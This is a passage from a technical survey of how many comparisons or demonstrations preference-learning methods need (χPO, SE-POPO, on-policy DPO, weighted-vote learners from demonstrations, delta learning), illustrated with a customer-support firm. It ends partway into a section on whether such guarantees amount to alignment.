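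The proof shows what the new penalty does. Let e be the typical error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from π_ref, which shrinks like 1/√n. On responses from another policy π, the error can be as large as √C_π · e, where C_π is that policy's own coefficient. The comparison policy has a fixed coefficient, but the learned policy may have a very large one, because training moves it towards responses that the fitted reward overrates. The χ² penalty subtracts about β · C_π from the policy's score, and

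√C_π · e − β · C_π ≤ e²/(4β)

however large C_π is. The penalty therefore absorbs the damage from drifting too far. The KL divergence can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the ratio, which is too slow to do the same. DPO's known guarantees therefore depend on the largest coefficient of any policy in Π, even when π_ref covers π* well.

Huang and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to the firm. Suppose π_ref writes a standard answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two unusual answers, P and Q, each appear once in 2,000 responses on average, and the rest are useless. The learner knows that one of P and Q has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that neither P nor Q appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour Q when P is the good one.

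With β = 0.05 and that mistaken reward, DPO returns Q 96% of the time, for an average reward of 0.02. Under the same conditions, χPO returns Q only 0.5% of the time and stays within 0.003 of the standard answer's reward. DPO does better in this case with a larger β, losing about 0.03 at β = 0.15, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β.

Huang and colleagues also tested χPO and DPO on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β reduced to 0.005, χPO won 51.6% after four passes and DPO 0.5%. Both methods do well in the standard setting, and χPO's advantage appears when training goes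 on too long or the penalty is too weak. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

### The cost of a large reward range

The number of comparisons χPO needs, like XPO's, includes the factor e^(4R), which is about 160,000 for R = 3. The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose an excellent answer has reward 9, a good one 8 and a useless one 0. Against the useless answer, the excellent one wins 99.988% of the time and the good one 99.966%. Telling these two rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 55,000 comparisons for each answer. In direct comparisons, the excellent answer beats the good one 73% of the time, so about 20 comparisons are enough.

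The choice of opponent is therefore crucial, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build their algorithm around it. Their method, SE-POPO, requests new labels during training and runs in about R stages:

1. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from the current policy and the other from an opponent that stays fixed for the whole stage. The first opponent is π_ref.
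2. After each label, the learner refits its policy with a DPO objective plus a bonus for policies that would beat the opponent often if their implied rewards were right. This encourages the learner to try responses whose quality is uncertain.
3. At the end of the stage, the learned policy becomes the next opponent.

A weak opponent is still useful at first, because a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best response does must be better than the opponent by a constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough that the current policy's responses rarely exceed its reward by more than 1. Chen and colleagues prove that a shortfall in win probability then means a reward shortfall at most 20R times as large. Without this condition, the factor can be exponential in R.

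The total number of comparisons is on the order of

d · R⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is about 2,200 for R = 3 and ten million for R = 10, where e^(4R) would be more than 10^17. Xie and colleagues had asked, in their work on XPO, whether any online algorithm could avoid the exponential factor. SE-POPO does so under the linear assumption, and Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to more general models.

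A firm with a fixed set of judgements can't change which answers were compared. If π_ref writes each of two excellent answers 1% of the time, only one pair in 5,000 sampled from it compares them with each other.

The measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each of SE-POPO (using a simplified objective), XPO and iterative DPO. On held-out prompts, their win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%, respectively. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length, they were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. A reward model supplied the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human judgements SE-POPO would save.

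### Why the rates differ

Depending on the result, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows like 1/ε², 1/ε or even log(1/ε). Much of the difference comes from what ε measures.

Under the KL-penalised objective, a policy π̂ falls short of the best value by exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), as derived above. When π̂ comes from a fitted reward with a small error, this divergence grows with the square of the error. For example, if π_ref produces two responses equally often, the true reward gap is 1 and β = 1, then estimating the gap as 1.1 lowers the objective by about 0.001, and estimating it as 1.2 lowers it by about 0.004. The squared error of a reward fitted to n comparisons shrinks like 1/n, so under good coverage the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best value grows like 1/(βε).

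The 1/(βε) rate is faster than 1/ε² only while β stays fixed. The average reward of π_β can fall below that of π* by at most β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref). In the firm's original binary problem, the policy that returns only good responses has a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, from π_ref, so this bound guarantees a loss below 0.05 only when β is about 0.03 or less. The actual loss is already below 0.05 at β = 0.2, because good and bad responses differ by a full unit of reward. With graded rewards, the gaps can be any size. To keep the loss below ε for all possible gaps, β must shrink in proportion to ε, and 1/(βε) becomes 1/ε² again.

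*Beyond RLHF*, which aims for an ideal language model π* instead of a high reward, connects that model to the labels by assuming that staff prefer y to y′ with odds

(π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x))^α

for some α above 0 (the paper writes γ for this exponent). This is the Bradley–Terry model with α · log π* as the reward. Choosing the policy that makes the labels most probable then brings the KL divergence from π* to the learned policy down to ε with about

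C_Π · log(|Π|/δ) / (α² · ε)

comparisons. Here C_Π measures how much larger the reward errors of policies in Π can be on π*'s responses than on the responses in the data. The hidden constants grow exponentially with the range of the implied rewards.

The 1/ε rate again comes from measuring error in a squared unit, here KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.005 allows the average of a reward between 0 and 1 to differ by as much as 0.05. To guarantee a difference of at most ε, the KL divergence must fall to 2ε², and the number of comparisons once more grows as 1/ε².

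The link between preference and probability is also a strong assumption, because it treats how often the ideal model writes a response as a measure of the response's quality. Suppose an ideal model gives half its probability to one stock answer and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 phrasings of an equally good answer. Each phrasing is 1,000 times less likely than the stock answer. With α = 0.5, the assumption implies that staff will prefer the stock answer to any given phrasing 97% of the time, though all are equally good. *Beyond RLHF* defends the assumption by arguing that it makes explicit what existing methods already assume.

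A second method from the same work fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy to minimise its KL divergence to the ideal model that the fitted reward implies. The result resembles RLHF with an added entropy term, which rewards varied responses. The method's bound multiplies the coverage coefficient only by the logarithm of the number of reward functions, so it needs fewer comparisons when the reward class is much smaller than the policy class. In a summarisation test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, its summaries beat human-written ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for RLHF. The method closest to DPO won 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO.

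The fastest rate appears when the program simply returns the response with the highest estimated reward, which corresponds to sampling at a temperature of zero. Suppose a question has two possible answers with a reward gap of g, and staff have compared them n times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most

e^(−2n · (σ(g) − ½)²).

For a gap of g = 1, 43 comparisons keep the expected loss below 0.01, and 86 keep it below 0.0001. For a fixed gap, the number of comparisons needed to keep the expected loss below ε grows like log(1/ε), even though the labels are noisy and come from a fixed set of responses. The policy depends only on the sign of the gap, so the gap's size doesn't have to be estimated accurately.

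This works because the gap doesn't shrink along with ε. If some prompts have near-ties, the amount of data needed depends on how common they are. Suppose the share of prompts with a gap below t is proportional to t, and the fitted reward differences have an error of at most e on every prompt. The program then chooses wrongly on a share of prompts proportional to e and loses at most e on each, so the average loss is at most proportional to e². Since e² shrinks as 1/n, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε. If the gaps can be as small as ε on every prompt, it again grows as 1/ε².

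### Comparisons from the current policy

The coverage coefficient C multiplies most of these rates, and it never improves when the set of comparisons is fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, analyses a learner that collects each new batch of comparisons from its latest policy. Each candidate policy reweights π_ref by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, and the learner tries to find the weights of the KL-penalised optimum.

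Each batch narrows down the possible weights, so the next policy is closer to the target. A policy close to the target generates the relevant responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative. In the worst case, a policy whose weights are at distance ρ from the target has a coverage coefficient of e^(2ρ). This is 403 at a distance of 3, 20 at 1.5 and 4.5 at 0.75. A batch large enough to halve the distance in the first round is therefore more than large enough to halve it again in the second.

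When each batch exceeds a threshold of order C, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The paper gives a total of about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons, where ε is the error in the weights. It also proves that any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. With C = 403 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the two totals are about 930 and 40,000.

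For very small ε, the logarithm can't account for all the labels needed. Even if a policy writes two responses equally often, comparisons between them are noisy, so estimating their reward gap to within ε takes about 4/ε² labels, or 400 for ε = 0.1 and 40,000 for ε = 0.01. New data can remove the factor of C, but not the noise in the labels. The result is best read as reducing the number of extra labels needed because of poor coverage, and this reduction is large when C is large and ε is moderate.

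This is also consistent with the earlier counterexample in which Online DPO never samples the better of two responses. The learner in that example had fewer comparisons than its poor coverage required, while each batch here exceeds the threshold. A learner with a smaller budget still needs to explore deliberately. The January paper describes one way to explore, which is to choose the pairs in advance so that their features cover every direction in which the weights could be wrong. This method needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C.

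The table leaves out constants and factors that depend on the reward range, except for SE-POPO. N is the number of candidate policies or reward functions. The third and fifth rows follow from the calculations above.

| Assumption | Feedback | Goal | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO: Bradley–Terry labels, and the policy class contains the penalised optimum | Fixed pairs from π_ref | Average reward within ε of π*'s | C · log N / ε² |
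| SE-POPO: preference probabilities linear in d features | New labels throughout training | Average reward within ε of the best | d · R⁷ · log N / ε² |
| Bradley–Terry labels, good coverage and fixed β | Fixed pairs from π_ref | KL-penalised reward within ε of the best | 1/(βε) |
| *Beyond RLHF*: preference odds are a power of the ideal model's odds | Fixed pairs | KL divergence from the ideal model at most ε | C_Π · log N / (α²ε) |
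| Two responses with a fixed reward gap g | Fixed pairs | Expected loss of the top-scoring response at most ε | log(1/ε) / g² for small g |
| On-policy DPO: policies linear in known features | New labels from each new policy | Weights within ε of the optimum | C · log(1/ε), plus about 1/ε² for label noise |

### Preferences that no reward explains

Everything so far assumes that the labels reflect a single reward function, but a firm's customers may have different ones. Suppose 75% of customers prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of reward, and the other 25% prefer B by 8 units. On average, B is better by 0.5. But if the firm pools its customers' judgements, A wins 66% of the comparisons. A would also win 66% if every customer preferred it by 0.67, and in that case A would be better on average. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations using only pooled comparisons.

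*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user and a continuous preference model, a learner can't recover the ranking by average reward unless it has some information about who made each judgement.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose customers fall into three equal groups that rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of customers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can explain these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), even though each customer's preferences are consistent. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three answers the same reward, so the model predicts that each answer in a pair is preferred 50% of the time.

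A standard target for such cases is the minimax winner, the policy π whose response has the highest worst-case probability of winning against any opponent π′. In the example, a policy that always returns A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A policy that returns each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more than half.

When the majorities are unequal, the minimax winner can differ sharply from the choice a fitted reward would favor. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If staff compare each pair equally often, A collects the most wins and gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward. But the minimax winner returns A only 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. C has the largest share because it beats A, which has the largest winning margin.

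Huang and colleagues adapt χPO to this target. Their algorithm fits a model of the preference probabilities to the fixed comparisons, then improves a policy by repeatedly playing it against its own latest version, with the χ² penalty keeping each version near π_ref. They measure the error by the duality gap, which is four times the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds ½. If every candidate policy has a χ²-divergence of at most C from π_ref, the number of comparisons their bound requires for a gap of ε grows like C²/ε². (The bound scales as C/√n for n comparisons, which implies C²/ε², although their discussion of the theorem gives C/ε².) The learner also needs enough unlabelled pairs from π_ref, and the preference model class and the policy class must contain the functions the algorithm searches for.

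This guarantee requires π_ref to cover more than the winner. With a reward, covering one good policy π* was enough to compete with it. Huang and colleagues prove that without a reward, covering a minimax winner is not enough. They construct two problems in which π_ref covers a minimax winner with a uniform coefficient of at most 2. Even an algorithm designed for just these two problems has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it receives.

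A similar case can be checked by hand. π_ref writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C. Staff prefer A to B exactly half the time. In one possible world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so A is the minimax winner. In the other, A and B swap roles, so B is the winner. The data are identical in both worlds. The best a learner can do is return each answer a third of the time, and in either world some opponent beats that mix 58% of the time.

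If preferences come from a reward function, two answers A and B that win equally often against each other have equal rewards, so a third answer C must do equally well against both. Comparisons between A and B therefore help predict how each would do against an unseen answer. Without a reward function, C could do better against one than the other, so the learner needs data that covers the likely challengers as well as the winner.

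### The open extension to graded rewards

None of these results characterizes which reward classes are learnable, as the alignment dimension does for binary rewards. Hanneke and colleagues pose this as an open problem for rewards between 0 and 1. In their setting, each training label identifies the better of two responses, and the learner must then beat a fresh response from π_ref with probability at least 1 − ε. They describe the setting as an offline variant of dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won.

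Hanneke and colleagues want a condition on π_ref that plays the role of γ-coverage. The existing measures, such as the concentrability coefficient and the E_M-divergence, all compare π_ref with some better policy π*. They ask whether the condition could depend on γ, ε and δ alone.

Part of the difficulty is the target of beating a fresh response from π_ref. Without ties, the best of nine responses from π_ref beats a tenth 90% of the time, however poor π_ref is, so a condition on its quality seems unnecessary. But responses can repeat, and if π_ref writes its best response 30% of the time, nothing it writes can strictly beat a fresh response more than 70% of the time. For this target, the condition on π_ref may have to limit ties among its best responses rather than guarantee good ones.

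When ties have probability zero and labels have no errors, the tournament argument still applies. If the comparison rules defined by the reward class have finite VC dimension, a learner can train an accurate comparator and use it to find the best response in a slate. It is less clear whether finite VC dimension is also necessary, because the learner only needs a response near the top and can make mistakes among lower-ranked ones.

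Hanneke and colleagues say that the label follows the true reward and don't mention annotator noise. With Bradley–Terry noise and rewards between 0 and 1, even a response with reward 1 would beat one with reward 0 in only 73% of noisy votes. The target would be unreachable if winning meant winning such a vote, so it would have to refer to the true rewards, with noise only in the training labels. A learner could then face near-ties that no practical number of comparisons could resolve. But choosing the worse of two nearly tied responses would hardly change how often the learner's response beats a fresh one, unless many responses have almost the same reward.

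## Learning from one good response instead of comparisons

The firm probably has an archive of answers that its best staff wrote to customers. Each answer is a demonstration, which is one good response to a prompt with no information about other responses. Training on the archive would require no new judgements, but the training data would include no responses marked as bad.

Demonstrations are one-sided evidence. They can rule out a standard that is too strict, because it would reject an answer known to be good. But they can't rule out one that is too lenient, because even a standard that accepts every answer is consistent with any set of demonstrations.

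Joshi and colleagues study how well a learner can do with such data. They assume a finite reward class R but nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among good responses. The learner must respond to new prompts with an average reward at most ε below the demonstrator's. If rewards are binary and the demonstrator is always right, the learner can give a bad response on at most a fraction ε of prompts.

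### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Supervised fine-tuning uses maximum likelihood, which looks for the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. This works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class Π. With m correct demonstrations, the shortfall is then at most 6 · ln(2|Π|/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. But to define such a class, the firm would have to model which of many good answers its staff prefer to write, including their choice of words. Joshi and colleagues show that if the reward class is small but Π is not, maximum likelihood can fail even with just two candidate standards.

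Suppose every question has two possible answers, a full answer and a one-line answer. A strict standard accepts only the full answer, and a lenient standard accepts both. The strict standard is correct, so staff always write full answers. Since the demonstrator is always right, the natural policy class contains every policy that returns only good answers under one of the two standards. Any policy in this class that returns full answers to the archived questions has the highest possible likelihood, even if it returns one-line answers to all other questions. If the archived questions make up 1% of what customers ask, that policy can be wrong 99% of the time.

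Other policies with the same likelihood give full answers everywhere, so a lucky choice among them would succeed. A smaller policy class removes the ambiguity but can make the result worse. Suppose the class has one policy for each standard, and that policy picks uniformly among the answers the standard accepts. For a single question, a wrong standard accepts a stock answer and nine others. The true standard accepts the stock answer and ten others, none of which the wrong standard accepts. Staff always send the stock answer, which has probability 1/10 under the wrong policy and 1/11 under the right one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong policy, whose answers are acceptable only 10% of the time. After 100 demonstrations, the wrong policy's likelihood is nearly 14,000 times that of the right one.

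The smaller class fails because it has no policy that always sends the stock answer. In both examples, the learner could succeed by returning an answer that both standards accept, without finding out which standard is true.

### A weighted vote among reward functions

A simple rule based on this idea discards every reward function that rejects a demonstrated answer, then returns the answer that most of the remaining functions accept. If all the remaining functions accept an answer in common, the rule returns such an answer and is right. If they have no accepted answer in common, the next demonstration eliminates at least one function. The rule therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, however many prompts there are.

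The rule can make almost half that many mistakes. Suppose R has 1,000 functions. On each question, every remaining function except r* accepts answer A, while r* and all but two of the others accept answer B. A wins by one vote, staff demonstrate B, and only the two functions that reject B drop out. The rule is wrong on 499 questions in a row.

Joshi and colleagues avoid this by weighting the votes. Every function starts with weight 1, and the learner then does the following for each prompt:

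1. Return the response with the largest total weight among the functions that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every function that rejects it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the response returned in step 1.

The learner never finds out whether its own response was good. It gives more weight to the functions under which the response is a mistake, in case one of them is true. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), which builds on this work, describes it as surprising that a learner without such feedback can limit its mistakes at all.

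The proof compares two groups of functions. Let P be the total weight of those that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's response, and Q the total weight of those that do the reverse. The learner returned the response with the largest total, so Q is at least P. Step 3 adds P to the total weight and step 2 removes at least Q, so the total never rises above its starting value, |R|. The true function r* accepts every demonstration, so it never loses weight, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes it has weight 2^M, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

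M ≤ log₂|R|.

For 1,000 functions, that is at most nine mistakes. In the example with answers A and B, r* has weight 4 after two mistakes, which is enough for B to win every later vote.

To turn this into a policy, the firm runs the algorithm once through its m demonstrations and saves the rule in force at each step. For each new prompt, the program picks one of the saved rules at random. Averaged over archives, its error is at most 9/m for 1,000 functions, so 90 demonstrations bring it down to 10%. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Joshi and colleagues use a gentler weight update and prove an error of at most

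(16 · ln|R| + 12 · ln(2/δ)) / m.

With δ = 0.01, reaching an error of 10% takes about 1,740 demonstrations. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 candidate standards required 231 judged slates, or 3,465 judgements, as well as γ-coverage. The demonstration learner doesn't need a reference policy.

If staff sometimes write bad answers, the firm needs more data. Suppose their average reward is 0.05 below the best possible. For the trained policy to come within 0.1 of the staff's average with 99% confidence, the bound requires about 13,700 demonstrations. As the allowed gap ε (0.1 here) shrinks, the number grows like 1/ε² for imperfect demonstrators and 1/ε for perfect ones.

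If a program may submit k answers and succeeds when any of them is good, it makes at most log|R|/log(k + 1) mistakes. It picks the answers one at a time, each time choosing the one accepted by the largest total weight of functions that reject all the earlier picks, and step 3 multiplies weights by k + 1 instead of 2. With 15 answers and 1,000 functions, the limit drops from nine mistakes to two. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. However, the firm still has its original problem, because someone has to find the good answer among the 15.

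Computation is a more serious obstacle. A direct implementation stores a weight for every function in R and searches all possible responses for the one with the most weight. If R consists of the settings of a neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂|R| is at most 32N, but the program may have to store as many as 2^(32N) weights. Even the mistake bound is of little use for a large network, because it allows up to 32 billion mistakes for a billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues hope for practical approximations and leave them to future work.

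### What a demonstrator can hide

The bound log₂|R| gives no guarantee for infinite classes. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke and colleagues determine which classes are learnable when each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers. They compare three kinds of training feedback: the full set of correct answers, whether one answer the learner proposes is correct, and one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator. The full set resembles an acceptance set, but covers all possible answers instead of only those in a slate.

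When the number of possible answers is finite, the same classes are learnable from full answer sets as from yes-or-no feedback. A class is learnable in either setting exactly when a generalised Natarajan dimension of the class is finite. This dimension is the largest number of prompts to which we can assign lists of several answer sets so that the class contains every combination of one set per prompt. No answer can be in every set on a prompt's list, because the learner could then safely return that answer.

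Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of reward functions is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the class of all intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its functions is learnable from full sets. The intersection of several functions accepts an answer only if all of them do, and it is undefined on prompts where they have no good answer in common.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the demonstrator shows only answers that all ℓ + 1 functions accept. The data fit each function equally well, so the learner must do well under each. If its error is at most ε under each function, its error under their intersection is at most (ℓ + 1)ε.

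Larger intersections don't matter because if some sets of at most ℓ answers each have no answer in common, then at most ℓ + 1 of them already have no common answer. We can find these by picking any one of the sets and, for each of its answers, adding another set that lacks it.

The proof that the condition is also sufficient is much harder. Hanneke and colleagues themselves proved the results on full sets and yes-or-no feedback for finitely many answers. They developed the rest, including the theory of demonstrations, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

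One of their examples needs only three answers. In the firm's terms, the program can pass the customer to a colleague, suggest a reset or suggest a new cable. There are two kinds of reward function:

- Passing the customer on is always good, and exactly one of the other two answers is good as well. Which one it is varies from question to question without any pattern.
- Passing the customer on is always bad, and the other two answers are always good.

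One full set is enough to learn this class. If the set includes passing the customer on, the program can always do that. Otherwise, it can always suggest a reset. A single yes-or-no answer about passing the customer on works just as well.

Suppose staff never pass customers on. Under the first kind of function, they demonstrate whichever of the other two answers is good. Under the second kind, both answers are always good, so staff might demonstrate exactly the same ones as under the first. The archive then doesn't show which kind is true.

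Suppose the second kind is true with probability 1/3, and that under the first kind a coin toss decides, for each question, whether a reset or a new cable is good. On a question outside the archive, passing the customer on is then wrong with probability 1/3. A reset and a new cable are each wrong with probability ⅔ · ½, which is also 1/3. So whatever the program does, it fails on a third of new questions on average. No archive is large enough to prevent this if customers ask enough different questions.

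The problem can be seen from the intersection condition. For some questions, a function of the first kind and the function of the second kind agree only on a reset, and for others they agree only on a new cable. Any pattern across questions is possible, so the full sets for old questions give no information about which answer the two functions agree on for a new question.

The example relies on a demonstrator with a fixed habit. If staff instead chose at random between the two good answers, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of seven demonstrations showed a customer being passed on, unless passing customers on was always bad. The theorem covers every possible demonstrator, including the least helpful.

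### The cost of high accuracy

Even when demonstrations are sufficient, learning can require far more of them than full sets. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for a class that meets the condition, on the order of ε^(−ℓ) demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For every ℓ of 2 or more, they also construct a class that needs about this many demonstrations but only about 1/ε full sets.

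For ℓ = 2, suppose the firm sells 100 products in 100 countries, and all 10,000 combinations are equally common. The program can offer a refund or a repair. For each combination, a coin toss picks one answer that is always good, and staff always demonstrate that one. The other answer is good too, unless it is a refund for one unknown product or a repair in one unknown country.

The demonstrated answers don't depend on which product or country is special, so neither can be learned from the archive. On a combination outside the archive, a refund is bad with probability 1/100 · ½, or 0.5%, and so is a repair. Demonstrations can reduce the error only by covering the combinations one at a time. After about 6,900 random demonstrations, half the combinations are still missing and the error is 0.25%. With full sets, about one example in 200 reveals the special product and about one in 200 reveals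 the special country. Around 1,060 examples are enough to identify both with 99% confidence, and almost no errors remain.

This agrees with the mistake bound of Joshi and colleagues. The class in the example has up to 2^10,000 · 10,000 reward functions, so log₂|R| is about 10,013, roughly the number of combinations.

The exponent ℓ applies to the worst class of a given dimension, and some classes with the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations. But for free text, ℓ is the number of acceptable responses to a prompt, with each wording counted separately. With just 20 such responses and ε = 0.1, ε^(−ℓ) is 10^20.

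No dimension determined by finite subclasses can identify the learnable classes if no fixed ℓ covers all prompts. The proof divides the prompts into infinitely many blocks. Block j has j + 2 possible answers, and a reward function for that block rejects one of them on each prompt in the block and accepts every answer on prompts outside it. The rejected answer is answer 1 on all but finitely many prompts in the block, and the exceptions can be anywhere in it. No algorithm can learn the whole class for a block, but random guessing has an error of only 1/(j + 2) on it.

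Pooling finitely many functions from each block's class gives a learnable class, because guessing is accurate enough in all the later blocks and the earlier ones contain only finitely many exceptions. If a dimension of this kind identified the learnable classes, it would be infinite for each block's full class, so block j would have a finite subclass of dimension at least j. Pooling these subclasses would then give a learnable class of infinite dimension, a contradiction.

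These theorems don't apply directly to the firm's original problem, because their learner has no slate from a reference policy. Selecting a good answer from a slate can be harder than naming one, as in the class with the reset and the new cable, or easier, as in the class Brukhim and colleagues constructed. Joshi and colleagues leave open how best to combine demonstrations with feedback on the learner's own responses.

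### When no reward function fits the archive

In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study a learner that answers T prompts in sequence. They determine the smallest number of mistakes it can guarantee, for both finite and infinite reward classes, when some function in the class fits the data.

They also drop that assumption and count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best function in the class. A function errs whenever its set of good answers differs from the true set. If the learner sees only demonstrations, this excess can grow in proportion to T, even for a class of three functions. If it also learns whether each of its own answers was right, the excess grows at most like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for a class with a finite dimension. If it sees the full sets of good answers, the excess for the class of three functions stays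 below a constant.

Hanneke and colleagues adapt the argument to a single question with three possible answers, A, B and C. Each of three candidate standards accepts a different pair. Suppose two thirds of customers accept only A and B, and a third accept only C. Staff demonstrate each answer a third of the time. The best standard, which accepts A and B, is wrong for the third of customers who accept only C. Returning A or B fails a third of the time, and returning C fails two thirds of the time.

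But the archive would look the same if A or B were the odd one out instead of C. The safest policy returns each answer a third of the time. However much data the archive holds, this policy fails with 4/9 of customers, 1/9 more than the best standard.

Joshi and colleagues define excess mistakes differently, by judging the learner with the reward function that accepts the most demonstrations. Pour and colleagues object that this function may also accept many wrong answers. If it accepted every response, no response would count as a mistake.

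### Learning from pairs of weak responses

A firm can create preference pairs without paying annotators by pairing each archived answer with a worse one from a weaker source. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether such pairs help even when the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes.

The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed responses from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models, either by imitating the better response in each pair or by running DPO on the pairs. In a separate experiment with 50,000 prompts, the better response came from the 8-billion-parameter model itself and the worse one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics,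 coding and similar skills.

| Model | Pairs | Before training | Imitating the better response | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Own response over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Imitation lowered the score every time, while DPO raised it slightly. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs in the last experiment, so that DPO favoured the smaller model's responses, the score fell to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which model's responses DPO favoured, not just on the use of DPO.

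The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. It scored 57.2 on average across 11 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 45.8, but DPO on pairs of their responses raised Tülu's average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses written by much larger models and judged by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models, both far weaker than Tülu, raised it to 59.3. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger Qwen model's response was better instead of having each pair judged. GPT-4o's judgments matched that assumption on about 80% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models.

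Imitation's failure is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that imitation matches the demonstrator. It isn't evidence against the weighted vote, because the experiments used ordinary maximum likelihood. The tournament's guarantee doesn't cover DPO's success, though, since the tournament discards pairs of bad responses as ties and returns only responses the reference policy wrote.

DPO can push a model far beyond the responses in its data. In a test that used the number of bold headings in a response as a simple measure of quality, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Imitation would have been better for getting three headings, because the pairs indicated only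 that more headings were better, not how many to use.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about linear classifiers. The true rule is a direction θ* in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier is more accurate when its direction is at a smaller angle to θ*. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards θ*, even when both teachers are worse than the student.

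For example, suppose the cosines of the angles to θ* are 0.9 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse one. The student then mislabels 14% of points and the teachers 33% and 40%. The useful signal is (0.5 − 0.3) · (1 − 0.9²) = 0.038. Any part of the teachers' difference that reinforces the student's existing errors works against this signal. If the teachers' errors point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the signal is larger than this opposing part about 99% of the time. Training must also stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors. Language models that learned from similar text may share many errors, so their errors may not point in random directions.

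Some pairs made the model worse even though the preferred response was better on average. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps generally gave larger gains, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one left Tülu worse than before, and the probability of both responses fell during training. Both were much better than Tülu's own, so DPO may have taught Tülu to avoid good answers along with slightly worse ones.

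## Whether such a guarantee amounts to alignment

Hanneke and colleagues introduce alignment as getting AI agents to behave as people intend. Their theorem guarantees something narrower, which is that the selector almost always returns a response that r* rates as good. The step from this guarantee to "the policy is aligned" needs four premises:

1. The labels reflect what people want.
2. The rule behind the labels belongs to the reward class R.
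3. New prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.
4. The errors that remain are tolerable.

The theorem assumes the second and third premises, along with γ-coverage. The proof does not use the first or fourth, but if either is false, a policy can meet the theorem's guarantee and still behave badly.

### When the labels miss a flaw

Suppose some of the firm's answers fix a router with a reset that also turns off its firewall. The customer's connection works again, and staff who read these answers mark them good. The rule behind the labels then gives them a 1, so returning such an answer counts as a success under the theorem.

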